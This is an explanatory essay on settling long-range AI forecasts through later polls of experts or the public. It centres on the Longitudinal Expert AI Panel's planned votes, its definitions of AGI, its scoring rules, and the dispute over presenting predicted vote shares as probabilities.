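# Settling long-range AI forecasts by later polls of experts or the public

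## Why would anyone settle an AI forecast with a poll?

People answer a forecasting question with a probability or a number, and the organisers later score these forecasts by comparing them with what happened. This is often difficult for forecasts about advanced AI, because nobody will have a record of what happened on some of the questions that people care about most. One remedy is to poll a panel of experts or a sample of the public and treat their answers as the outcome.

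### The parts of a forecasting question

A forecasting question can be scored if it has a claim, a date and a rule for deciding whether the claim was right. For example, the claim might be that the United States will have more than 800,000 employed lawyers, the date might be May 2030, and the rule might be to use the figure from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Forecasters call the decision, made under rules fixed in advance, the resolution.

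Most of the trouble in settling a forecast comes from the rule for deciding the outcome. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports that Metaculus, a large forecasting website, has historically annulled about 8% of its questions, meaning it cancelled them unscored because their rules yielded no fair answer. Even questions about ordinary events at most three months away can need annulling. In the autumn of 2025, the same researchers had AI agents write 1,499 such questions, on topics including court cases, markets and diplomacy, all due by the end of that year. An expert forecaster worked through 100 of them by hand and found three that needed annulling, all because data were missing. A US government shutdown had stopped one data series, and the permitted sources did not publish the figures for the other two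 questions.

Forecasters can also interpret the same question differently. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that they had to leave a question about AI in school classrooms out of their analysis, even though they had vetted it, because forecasters interpreted it in opposing ways.

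### Why artificial general intelligence resists a rule

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, loosely, an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work that people do. Scoring a forecast of AGI requires a more precise definition, and the proposed definitions differ a great deal. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted and the authors checked, describes eight. OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work", which leaves open which tasks count and how many of them make "most". Another definition splits human cognition into ten domains and gives AI systems a percentage score (27% for GPT-4, 57% for GPT-5). A third considers only AI's effects, which must be at least as large as those of the agricultural or industrial revolution.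 A system could easily meet one of these definitions and fail the others.

AI forecasts can differ by decades depending on which milestone the question asks about. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of that 69-year gap may reflect real expectations about how slowly employers would adopt such machines, and some may come from how the questions were worded.

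Sarma and colleagues separate three things a forecaster might mean: a capable system exists somewhere, people use it widely, or society has measurably changed. In their example, a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. Productivity gains in American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories adopted electricity, though software spreads faster than wiring. A forecaster asked only about "AGI by 2040" can't tell which of the three to forecast.

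A question writer can respond by narrowing the claim to something checkable, such as a score on a named test, but the test may not measure what people wanted to know. Sarma and colleagues argue that forecasting platforms have to narrow their AGI questions in this way, and that because narrower targets are easier to reach, the platforms' dates are probably too early for AGI in the broader sense. In early 2026 the Metaculus community's median was about 2033, well before the surveyed researchers' 2047. The Metaculus forecasters were a different group and had three more years of news, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the definition alone. A narrow claim can also mislead in the other direction. If it names one particular feat, it may turn out false only because no laboratory tried it.

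The other response is to describe the thing itself as faithfully as possible. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job. It must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. This is a good description, but applying it literally would require a list of the tasks in every such occupation, a measure of how well strong professionals performed them in 2025 (the definition's baseline year), and a trial of the AI system on all of them. Without that work, two careful experts could look at the same system and disagree about whether it meets the definition for auditors or for tax lawyers. So the institute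 added a different rule, under which AGI counts as having arrived if more than half of the LEAP panelists agree that it exists.

Questions about AI's overall effect on society are even harder to settle. LEAP's panelists also gave probabilities for AI's place on a "technological Richter scale" proposed by the writer Nate Silver. The levels ran from 5 (a leading brand of windscreen wipers) to 10 (the rise of humans). Experts gave AI a 32% chance of reaching at least level 9, the level of agriculture or the Industrial Revolution, by 2040, while members of the public gave it 22%. The organisers told participants that they would not resolve the question because it "is inherently subjective", and offered prizes for thoughtful explanations instead, so these forecasts will never be scored.

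### A question with a record behind it, and one without

In another LEAP question, panelists forecast the share of US electricity that will be used to train and run AI systems. The median expert expected 7% in 2030, compared with an estimated 1% in 2024. This question is settled by credible reports from bodies such as the US Energy Information Administration and the International Energy Agency, or from peer-reviewed publications. Such evidence is usually called ground truth, meaning a record or measurement of the outcome that does not depend on a panel's opinion.

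Murphy and colleagues note that no official body currently reports even this figure, and the 1% is their own estimate. They count all the electricity that specialised AI servers use, because it is hard to determine in practice what the servers are running. If credible reports don't appear, the institute will settle the question with input from at least three experts, so the method differs from a poll only in degree. But the experts would be estimating a physical quantity, and a better measurement could later correct them.

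The second question is whether AI progress by the end of 2030 will have been slow, moderate or rapid. Murphy and colleagues wrote a description of several paragraphs for each. In the slow world, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots need a consistent environment and occasional help to load a dishwasher. In the moderate world, AI can do almost all such jobs that would take up to five days, and it drafts novels that a mainstream publisher would release after ordinary editing. In the rapid world, no human freelance programmer can outperform AI, a single AI agent can write a novel of prize-winning quality and negotiate its film contract, and robots can wash dishes and fix plumbing at the same time.

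The capabilities described in each scenario may not arrive together. Sarma and colleagues think it possible that AI will remain "jagged", exceptional in some domains and weak in others, in which case AI in 2030 might match the rapid scenario in programming and the slow one in robotics. There is no objective way to weigh writing a novel against loading a dishwasher. Murphy and colleagues concede that reasonable people may disagree with their descriptions, and ask panelists to choose the scenario that fits best "in sum". The institute plans to ask its panel in December 2030 which scenario best matches AI capabilities to date, and the answers will settle the question. Murphy and colleagues call this result "ground truth" too, which stretches the term because the result rests only on the panelists' opinions.

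A poll keeps the question that people actually argue about and still produces a result on a known date. The organisers could have replaced the three descriptions with a benchmark score, but they would have learned only about the benchmark. They could also have left the question unscored, like the one about the Richter scale, but then they could not have checked who was right. Somebody already has to exercise judgement when official figures fail to appear. A poll makes this open and orderly, and it is better to say years ahead who will judge and what they will be asked.

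### Two polls that are easy to confuse

In 2025, experts who answered the question about rapid progress gave "rapid" an average probability of 23% and "slow" 28%, which leaves about half for "moderate". One poll collected these forecasts and a later poll will settle them, so the two polls are easy to confuse.

The 2025 exercise was a forecast survey. Respondents made predictions that could not yet be checked, and the spread of their answers indicated how uncertain the matter was. The vote in December 2030 will be a resolution poll, a later poll whose result settles a forecasting question. Its respondents will judge the AI systems that exist by then. An even split would be a nuisance, because the organisers need an answer. Some people may well take part in both.

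News reports that "experts say 2047" refer to a forecast survey. Such a survey does not settle any forecast, however many thousands of researchers reply, and a different median a year later would not show that the first was wrong. A forecast survey can also be about the result of a future resolution poll. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that its median expert sees an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. That 80% is the expert's estimate of the chance that a majority of the panel will one day agree that AGI exists.

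### What a wrong verdict costs

The verdict determines which forecasters get credit. For yes-or-no questions, LEAP and many other projects use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives yes a 30% chance scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if the answer is yes and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 if it is no.

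The squaring has a purpose. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance is *q* but reports *p*. The score that she should expect is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

She can't change the last term, and the first is smallest, at zero, when *p* equals *q*. If she believes 30% and says so, her expected score is 0.21. If she says 50% to look bolder, or 10% to look more sceptical, it rises to 0.25. A scoring rule is called proper if people expect their best score when they report what they believe. Murphy and colleagues caution that the incentive can fail if payment doesn't rise in step with accuracy, since large prizes for the top few may tempt people towards more extreme forecasts.

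All of this assumes that the panel's verdict is correct. Suppose one forecaster says 30% and another says 80%, and the event doesn't happen, but the panel votes that it did. A correct verdict would have given the first forecaster a score of 0.09 and the second 0.64 (lower is better). The wrong verdict gives them 0.49 and 0.04, so the worse forecaster gets the prize and the reputation. Over time, wrong verdicts also distort forecasters' incentives, because a forecaster who expects the panel to be wrong scores best by predicting its mistake.

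On short-range questions, some of this averages out. When an expert checked 100 of the automated resolutions in the study by Bosse and colleagues, two were plainly wrong and two more should have been annulments. A single flipped verdict changes the score on a 30% forecast by 0.40, but it moves the average over 100 questions by only 0.004. The gap between two of the AI models the study compared, Gemini 3 Pro at 0.134 and GPT-5 at 0.149, was nearly four times that. Forecasters need to be scored on many questions in any case, because each question yields only a yes or a no, and it takes many of them to tell a good 70% forecast from a poor 60% one. But there is only one question about whether AGI exists by a given year, and it may take decades to come due, so a wrong verdict on it can't be averaged out.

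The panelists may misjudge what AI can do. The scenarios for 2030 run from songwriting to solar-cell chemistry to plumbing, and no computer scientist or economist will have first-hand knowledge of them all. A bigger panel helps if people's mistakes are independent, but panelists read the same news and hear one another's opinions, and adding respondents won't correct a mistake they share. The result may also depend on when the poll is taken. A panel that has just watched a year of striking product launches might vote for "rapid" in December 2030, while the same people, asked about the same systems in 2035, might call them moderate.

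## Which AI forecasts will be settled by polls, and under what rules?

Murphy and colleagues list 18 questions from LEAP's first three survey waves, all from 2025. They plan to settle nine from records such as job statistics, drug sales and benchmark scores, three by a vote of the panel, and one by polls of American adults. Two more, including the classroom question that forecasters misread, will be settled by the panel's own estimates if no suitable figures appear. The other three will never be scored. LEAP added a vote on AGI in 2026, and users of at least one prediction market also vote on AGI.

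### LEAP's three ways of finding an answer

Murphy and colleagues prefer to settle questions with ground truth, either from a reputable data source or from research they commission. These questions usually have fallbacks. For example, LEAP's panelists forecast the best score any AI model will achieve on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch's published results will normally settle the question. If Epoch changes the problems, the institute will pay for a test on the April 2025 version. If that proves impossible, the institute will decide with the help of at least three experts from outside the panel.

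Small votes also settle some questions under these rules. One question is whether AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. If the people who solve one testify that AI helped them, five specialists will vote on whether the AI's contribution was original and important, and whether the solution would probably have been impossible without it. *Long list of AI questions*, a catalogue of possible tournament questions, includes many written to be settled by a similar body, a "resolution council".

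Where good data don't exist, the institute uses what it calls dynamic resolution. On the resolution date, it asks LEAP panelists for a nowcast, their best estimate of the current situation, and uses the result as the answer. One 2025 question is about the share of American work hours in which people use generative AI. The institute will settle it with a new edition of a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis study if one appears, or otherwise with a comparable study it selects. The panel will estimate the figure only if neither exists.

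This order is sensible, though the study's estimates can also change. Forecasters saw a baseline of 2% for 2024, but a later version of the study put the figure between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. The median expert's forecast of 18% for 2030 was nine times the original baseline, but little more than four times the revised midpoint.

Murphy and colleagues support nowcasts by citing earlier research in which pooled expert forecasts of a similar form proved accurate. That gives some reason to trust a panel's estimate of a quantity such as work hours, but less reason to trust a vote on which of three scenarios best describes the state of AI, because no later measurement can correct such a vote.

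LEAP's remaining method uses intersubjective metrics, which reward participants according to how their answers compare with other participants' answers. The institute would pool the panel's forecasts and treat the result as the answer, without waiting for a record of the outcome. Murphy and colleagues name two candidate metrics, reciprocal scoring and choice matching, and are running experiments to help them choose. No question in the first three waves uses this method.

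The instructions for two of the panel votes may seem to contradict this, because they include a promise to use an intersubjective metric that gives people a reason to answer truthfully. Both can be true if the later vote alone determines the outcome and the metric only determines who gets a reward, but Murphy and colleagues don't say so explicitly.

### How the institute will score the answers

The scoring rule depends on the form of the answer. Murphy and colleagues use the Brier score for the probability of an event. For an uncertain quantity, they typically ask for three values, which the forecaster thinks the outcome has a 25%, a 50% and a 75% chance of falling below. Suppose she gives the value *x* for the chance *c*, and the outcome is *y*. Her penalty is

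*c*(*y* − *x*) if *y* is above *x*, and (1 − *c*)(*x* − *y*) if *y* is below *x*.

Suppose her 25% value for AI's share of US electricity is 5%. If the true share turns out to be 9%, she was four points too low and her penalty is 0.25 × 4 = 1. If it is 1%, she was four points too high and her penalty is 0.75 × 4 = 3. The uneven penalty gives her a reason to name a value that she expects the outcome to exceed three times out of four.

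For other questions, forecasters give a single number, and the score is the squared distance between that number and the outcome. In LEAP's question about the cognitive limitations of AI, for example, forecasters predict what percentage of panelists will call each limitation serious. A forecaster does best on average by reporting the probability-weighted average of the results she considers possible, even if she doesn't expect that exact result. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that 20% or 80% of panelists will agree. Answering 50% gives a squared error of 900 in both cases, while answering 20% gives either 0 or 3,600, which averages 1,800.

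### Three votes of the LEAP panel

The first vote, in December 2030, will be on whether AI progress has been slow, moderate or rapid. The three descriptions concern what AI can do, whether or not people use it. A capability counts only if running the system costs no more than a suitable professional would have earned in 2025 for the same amount of time, and if the results are typically at least as reliable as a professional's.

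The forecasting question asks what percentage of panelists will choose each description, so the vote needs no majority. The average answers of 23% for rapid and 28% for slow are predicted vote shares under that wording. The paper's first release presents them as probabilities, an interpretation that the blogger titotal disputes in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

The scoring method could change who wins. Suppose Ann predicts 28% for slow, 49% for moderate and 23% for rapid, while Ben predicts 5%, 90% and 5%. The panel then splits 30%, 50% and 20%. If the institute compares the predictions with the vote shares, Ann wins easily because all her numbers are within three points. If it counts only "moderate" as correct and scores the predictions as probabilities, Ben wins because he gave it 90%. The question's wording fits the comparison with vote shares better, but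 Murphy and colleagues describe the answers as probabilities that add up to 100%.

The second vote is due in January 2031 and concerns the flaws of AI systems. In the first wave, panelists described these flaws in their own words, and the institute grouped the answers into seven limitations for the second wave:

- AI systems make things up.
- Their reasoning is shallow outside mathematics and coding.
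- They lack long-term memory.
- They do badly on tasks for which they have no training.
- They can't reliably notice their own errors or keep learning.
- They cope poorly with the physical world.
- They can't coordinate well with other AI systems.

Panelists will agree or disagree that each of these limitations remains serious, and the outcome will be the percentage who agree. A limitation is serious if it continues to constrain the economic value or real-world impact of the best AI systems. Read literally, this is a low bar, since almost any flaw reduces a product's value a little. Two panelists who agree on how often AI makes things up could therefore vote differently. Forecasters have to guess both how good AI will be and how strictly the panel will read "serious".

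The third vote, on 31 December 2030, is about why people didn't adopt AI faster. The nine possible barriers are unreliable AI systems, cultural resistance, restrictive regulation, cost, poor data, the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work, too few uses, too few people with the right skills, and a backlash against AI's effects on minds, relationships and the environment. Panelists must say whether each "turned out to be a significant barrier" over the previous five years, relative to popular expectations about adoption. Unsure panelists must choose the closer answer.

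This is hard for panelists, who have to remember what people expected in 2025, compare it with what happened, and decide how much of any shortfall to blame on, say, regulation. The wording is also ambiguous, because a panelist who thinks regulation slowed AI considerably but adoption still met popular expectations could reasonably vote either way.

The institute's plans for a panel that changes or disappears vary from vote to vote. For the scenario vote, it would recruit new experts, with 40% from computer science, 10% from economics, 15% from industry and 35% from policy. For the vote on limitations, it would first try reweighting the existing panel's answers and recruit a new panel only if that failed. The target for that vote is 30% computer scientists and 20% economists, with the other shares unchanged. Two votes planned for neighbouring months could therefore use panels with different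 mixes of experts. This may not matter much, because the expert groups' forecasts rarely differed significantly in 2025. The rules for the vote on barriers include no plan for replacing the panel.

LEAP's panelists will not vote on the technological Richter scale, although the question names the institute and the panel as its "resolution body". The organisers could have planned to ask panelists in 2040 which level AI had reached, but they object that the question is too subjective. It is more subjective than the scenarios for 2030, though only by degree. The scenarios describe tasks that an AI system can or can't do, while the Richter levels require a comparison with electricity or agriculture, but both call for subjective weighing.

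The institute has instead repeated the Richter question to see how opinions change. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that 264 experts and superforecasters answered it both in 2025 and in April or May 2026. The experts' average expected level for 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Both groups now expect more from AI, but these figures can't show whether the earlier or the later forecasts were better.

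### The vote on AGI

The same survey in 2026 asked panelists for the probability that, before 2100, more than 50% of LEAP panelists will agree that AGI exists, and for the year in which they would expect this if it happens. It used the institute's demanding definition of AGI, which requires a system to beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at a limited cost.

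The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel will agree before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert put a 25% chance on agreement by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

These years assume that agreement comes at some point. If there is an 80% chance that it ever comes, and a 50% chance that it comes by 2050 if it does, the chance of agreement by 2050 is 40%. The same calculation gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, so the chance reaches one half only in the late 2050s. This is rough, because the median answers to separate questions may come from different people. Still, a headline that experts expect AGI by 2050 would wrongly imply at least an even chance by that year.

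A footnote in the institute's announcement defines AGI differently from the main text. It dates AGI to the first year in which an AI product on the market outperforms the best humans at the great majority of non-physical work tasks, and it omits the cost limit and the vote. A system that was better than 95% of professionals at everything, but not as good as the very best, could meet the definition in the main text and fail the one in the footnote. A system that beat the best humans at most office tasks but was useless in one occupation would meet only the footnote's definition. The panelists probably saw the main text's wording, which is more precise, but the two versions could produce dates years apart.

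The announcement also leaves some doubt about who will vote. The institute specified a panel of experts for the scenarios, but here it refers only to "LEAP panelists", a term it also uses for participating superforecasters and members of the public. By late 2025, 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public had joined. If everyone's vote counted equally, the public would have 78% of the votes. The public has generally expected slower progress than the experts.

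Turnout raises a similar problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports 277 expert respondents. A majority of those would be 139 people, but a majority of all 339 experts would be 170. The difference matters more here than in the 2030 votes, because a few votes near the 50% line would decide whether AGI counted as having arrived, while in the 2030 votes they would move a percentage by about a point.

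The experts who responded to LEAP's first wave were 37 on average. They would be about 62 in 2050 and 112 in 2100, so other people will have to cast many of the votes. The institute would also have to repeat the poll often enough to identify the first year with a majority, and using that year to settle forecasts can favour early dates. The announcement gives no timetable and no plan for replacing the panel.

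### Polls outside the panel

LEAP will use public opinion polls to settle its question about what percentage of American adults will say they use AI for companionship at least once a day. The median expert expected 15% in 2030 and 30% in 2040. Respondents will report only their own behaviour, so they won't have to judge the state of AI.

The institute will use the most recent reliable national poll from the 12 months before each deadline. If there isn't one, it will survey at least 1,000 adults itself, keeping the wording as close as it can to that of earlier polls. With a sample of 1,000 and a true figure of 15%, chance alone would typically move the result by up to about two points in either direction.

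A poll's wording could affect the result more than chance does. The starting figure of 6% comes from a July 2025 poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, which asked about "companionship" and let respondents decide what that meant. LEAP's rules also allow polls that mention emotional support, social interaction or simulated relationships. A poll that listed all of these might produce a higher figure even if nobody had changed their habits.

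Manifold, a prediction market where people bet with play money, has a more open-ended vote. In *What will be the first year that a poll majority says had AGI?*, the creator promises to ask users at the start of each year whether there was AGI in the year just ended. The market stays open until more than 50% of respondents say yes, and the year they were asked about wins. The creator won't count manipulated results and promises to consult the site's moderators openly if manipulation occurs.

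The poll deliberately leaves AGI undefined. The creator argues that nobody knows which of the many proposed definitions people will eventually adopt, so the market leaves the meaning to future voters. This avoids the mismatch that LEAP's footnote creates, but traders have to predict how people will use the word as well as what AI will be able to do. A year could win because AI had improved or because people had begun to use "AGI" more loosely.

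So far the market provides little evidence about either. Only six people had traded in it, and no answer had a price above 14%. The years from 2032 to 2035 were priced at 9% or 10% each. Its voters are whichever users choose to respond, so the group can change from one January to the next.

The plan also relies on one person remembering to hold the poll. When the question about 2024 was due, another user made a stand-in poll, noting that the creator was on a break from the site. The published rules don't cover missed years or whether a stand-in poll counts. The table lists the arrangements for each poll.

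| Subject | Who votes | What they answer | When | Threshold | If the poll or panel is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI progress by 2030 | LEAP experts | Which of three descriptions fits best | December 2030 | None; the result is a share for each | Institute recruits experts in fixed proportions |
| Cognitive limitations | LEAP experts | Whether each of seven remains serious | January 2031 | None; the result is the share who agree | Institute reweights the answers or recruits a similar panel |
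| Barriers to adoption | LEAP experts | Whether each of nine was significant | 31 December 2030 | None; the result is the share who agree | No stated plan |
| AGI | "LEAP panelists" | Whether AGI exists | Before 2100; no timetable in the announcement | More than 50% | No plan in the announcement |
| Work hours with generative AI | LEAP panel, only if no suitable study exists | Their best estimate of the share | End of 2025, 2027 and 2030 | None; the result is an estimate | No stated plan; the estimate is already the last resort |
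| AI companions | US adults | Whether they use AI this way every day | Within 12 months before January 2028, 2031 and 2041 | None; the result is a share | Institute surveys at least 1,000 adults |
| AGI on Manifold | Users who respond | Whether there was AGI in the past year | Start of each year | More than 50% | No stated plan; a user made a stand-in poll for 2024 |

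## What does a forecast of a future poll say about the event itself?

A metaprediction is a prediction of what other people will say. LEAP's panelists made one when they predicted how the panel will vote on AI progress in December 2030. Such a forecast gives some information about AI progress, but it can differ widely from the chance that progress will be rapid. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published a metaprediction as though it were the chance of rapid progress.

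### How a vote share became a probability

The panelists had predicted shares of the vote. But when Murphy and colleagues released the first results on 10 November 2025, they wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble the rapid scenario. The institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP* (2025), left out "most closely" and gave a 23% chance of the rapid scenario itself.

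The figure soon came up in an argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site. David Mathers, a superforecaster who had answered the survey, told another user, Yarrow Bouchard, that the figure should change her mind about AGI. She gave AGI less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of arriving by the end of 2032. She read the relevant part of the paper and responded with a post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025).

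Bouchard complained that even "slow" describes a lot of progress, which may have pulled people's answers upwards. Bouchard also objected that the results left out the words "best matching". If AI barely improves before 2030, "slow" will still be the best match, even though its description includes robots that can load a dishwasher. The experts' 28% for "slow" is therefore not a forecast that such robots will exist. Connacher Murphy, the paper's first author, agreed that the results needed the words "best matching" and promised to add them, but he defended presenting the results as probabilities.

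On 20 November Bouchard added a more basic objection, that the respondents hadn't given probabilities. Suppose one panelist is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose "slow", and another is 99% sure. Both should answer 30%. She compared this to an election forecast in which Joe Biden wins 55% of the vote, where his chance of winning might be 70%, 80% or 90%, but not 55%.

Her example leaves out the likely error in the predicted share. In a two-candidate race, a candidate predicted to get 55% of the vote has about an 84% chance of a majority if errors in such predictions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of five points. If the standard deviation is ten points, the chance is about 69%. LEAP didn't ask panelists how sure they were of their predicted shares.

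Bouchard tried a few times to make this case herself, then handed the argument to titotal, who raised it with the institute. By 2 December the institute had changed both the paper and the announcement, which now say that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will choose "rapid". Mathers admitted that he had misread the question too. He had thought it asked for the chance that a scenario would get the most votes, and he called his mistake decent evidence that the question was too confusing to be useful.

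### From the poll back to the event

In an account of the error published on 6 December, titotal separates three questions that the paper had run together:

- What is the chance that progress will be rapid?
- What is the chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common answer?
- What share of the panel will choose "rapid"?

The survey asked for the share. A footnote in the paper described something close to the second question, but the main text reported the results as answers to the first.

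The first two are linked by a short formula. Let *p* be the chance that progress will be rapid. Let *a* be the chance that the panel picks "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and *b* the chance that it picks "rapid" if progress isn't. The panel can reach this verdict correctly or by mistake, so the chance that it does is

*r* = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*.

In titotal's example, a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She thinks the panel has a 90% chance of recognising rapid progress if it happens, and a 20% chance of wrongly choosing "rapid" if it doesn't. She should therefore put the chance that the panel chooses "rapid" at about 36% (0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2), compared with 23% for the event itself.

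This can happen even if the panel doesn't lean towards "rapid". If it has a 10% chance of error in either direction, the forecast is still 28%. Non-rapid futures are more likely, so the panel is more likely to vote "rapid" by mistake than to miss a rapid future. Equal error rates pull every forecast towards 50%, so if the event had an 80% chance, the forecast of the same panel's vote would be 74%.

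The two numbers agree when the forecaster trusts the panel completely or when the two kinds of mistake cancel out, so titotal's claim that they agree only in the first case is slightly too strong. With *p* at 23% and *a* at 90%, the mistakes cancel when *b* is about 3%. But a reader who sees only the final forecast cannot tell whether they cancel.

To get from the poll forecast back to the event, rearrange the formula:

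*p* = (*r* − *b*)/(*a* − *b*).

The table applies this to a poll forecast of 23%. Each row describes a forecaster who could honestly give that answer.

| Chance the panel picks "rapid" if progress is rapid | Chance it picks "rapid" if progress isn't | Implied chance of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 70% | 5% | 28% |
| 50% | 0% | 46% |

If *a* equals *b*, the panel's verdict doesn't depend on what happened, and the formula divides by zero. In another of titotal's examples, one forecaster says there is a 50% chance that the panel will choose "rapid" because she thinks rapid progress is 50% likely and the panel will judge it correctly. Another says 50% because he thinks the panelists are "monkeys" who answer at random, so his forecast is compatible with any view of AI.

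Since *b* can't be negative, the formula implies that *p* can't be higher than *r*/*a*. Suppose someone forecasts 23% for the poll and thinks the panel is at least 50% likely to recognise rapid progress if it happens. She can't give rapid progress more than a 46% chance without being inconsistent. The formula doesn't set a minimum above zero, because a forecaster who considers rapid progress impossible could still give 23% if she thinks the panel is that likely to report it by mistake.

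### What number should a panelist give?

The LEAP question asked for a share of the votes, and the best answer depends on how the institute scores it. Bouchard illustrated the difficulty with Eyjafjallajökull, a volcano in Iceland. Suppose a survey asks what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that it has erupted again. They will almost all say yes or almost all say no. Without knowing the scoring rule, someone who thinks an eruption is 51% likely can't tell whether to answer 51% or 100%.

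The best single forecast of a poll result depends on the scoring rule, as an example from titotal shows. A forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 49 of 57 panelists to vote "rapid" if it happens and 13 if it doesn't. Under squared error, she should report the mean of her forecast, a vote share of about 37%. Under absolute error, which penalises the size of the miss rather than its square, she should report the median, about 23%.

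Under absolute error, if the forecaster raises an answer between 13 and 49 by one, she moves it one further from 13, which has a 77% chance of being right, and one closer to 49, which has a 23% chance. This adds 0.54 to her expected error, so she should lower her answer to 13. The best answer depends on which side has more than half of the probability, not on how far away 49 is, so absolute error rewards the median.

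Squared error makes a large miss disproportionately expensive, so a distant outcome pulls harder on the answer than a near one. The best answer *x* is where the two pulls balance:

0.77(*x* − 13) = 0.23(49 − *x*).

The solution is 21.3, the probability-weighted mean of 13 and 49. She should therefore report about 37% of the panel under squared error and about 23% under absolute error. titotal instead gives 20 panelists (35%) and 11 panelists (20%), which don't follow from these inputs, though the argument still holds with the corrected figures. The printed results would roughly fit inputs of 11 and 51 panelists (20% and 90% of 57), so titotal may have changed the inputs without redoing the sums.

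The scoring rule also affects how much we can learn from the answer. Under absolute error, a forecaster who gave rapid progress a 5% chance and one who gave it 45% would both answer 13. Under squared error, they would answer about 15 and 29. According to titotal, the institute scores this question by squared error, the more informative rule. Under that rule, the formula for *r* still holds if *a* and *b* are the expected vote shares in each case, and the table can be read the same way.

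In the volcano question, *a* is close to 100% and *b* is close to zero, so the best answer under squared error is the probability of an eruption. Presenting vote shares as probabilities would be harmless in this case. For the same to be true of "rapid" progress, nearly all respondents in 2030 would have to agree, and the question includes a warning that reasonable people may disagree about the scenarios.

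This also matters for comparisons between groups. The public generally expects less progress than experts do, but Murphy and colleagues noted an exception. The average member of the public gave "rapid" 26%, three points more than the average expert. The gap was larger than sampling error would explain, but it needn't come from different views of AI. Suppose an expert and a member of the public both give rapid progress a 10% chance and both expect 80% of panelists to recognise it. If the expert expects 17% of panelists to choose "rapid" when progress isn't rapid, and the member of the public expects 20%, they will answer 23% and 26%.

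All this assumes that respondents worked out the best answer, which few probably did. The question runs to three and a half pages, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and doesn't restate the task at the end. The institute promised an "intersubjective metric" in the instructions but didn't specify the scoring rule that panelists needed to calculate the best answer. As titotal argues, many people probably gave their own probability of rapid progress or, like Mathers, the chance that "rapid" would win. Nobody knows how many gave each kind of answer, so even the corrected wording, which accurately describes the institute's question, may not describe what people answered.

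### The case for asking about the panel

Murphy and his co-author Ezra Karger gave titotal several reasons for the design, the most important being that the institute can score the forecasts. In 2030 people may disagree about which scenario came true, leaving no agreed outcome to compare with a forecaster's own probability of "rapid". The vote will produce a number that forecasts can be compared with, which will give some evidence about which groups forecast well.

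Karger also argued that a question about the panel separates a person's private opinion from the group's. He imagined a panelist, Bob, who will call the world "rapid" whatever happens with AI, so asking for his own verdict is useless. But Bob may know that his colleagues are less likely to vote that way, and a question about their votes gives him a reason to say so, because the institute can reward him for accuracy.

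This argument is stronger than it first appears, because milder forms of Bob's problem are common. Murphy mentioned under Bouchard's post that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened by 2025, while Bouchard considered the same scenario close to AGI. If these people gave their own probabilities of "slow", their answers would partly reflect how they interpreted four paragraphs of description. If they predicted the vote instead, they would all be forecasting the same thing, however they interpreted the scenarios. A commenter on titotal's post added that surveys often ask about other people's views because respondents may be more candid that way.

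A forecaster has to allow for mistakes by the December 2030 panel even if there is no fact about whether progress was "rapid" beyond what informed people would judge. In that case, a vote by an ideal panel would be the event itself, with *a* at 100% and *b* at zero, but the actual panel will be a particular group of people with limited time and knowledge.

In reply, titotal argues that one question can't separate a forecaster's view of AI from his view of how the panel will vote. If Bob says that 50% of the panel will choose "rapid", he might be uncertain about progress and trust the panel, or be sure about progress and expect the panel to split. The institute learns how well Bob predicts the vote, which is useful, but readers of the paper wanted to know what experts think about AI.

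Karger's other defence was that the error has no large effect on the paper's five main findings, because each has several pieces of evidence behind it. This is mostly right. For example, only three of the 14 questions used to compare experts with the public are about shares of the panel. The claim that experts expect slower progress than the leaders of AI companies relied more on the 23%, because the paper's other evidence for it concerned office jobs and a mathematics prize. But that claim also holds at the ceiling of 46%. Even a generous reading of the answers leaves the average expert far from Elon Musk's statement in December 2024 that AI would almost certainly exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030.

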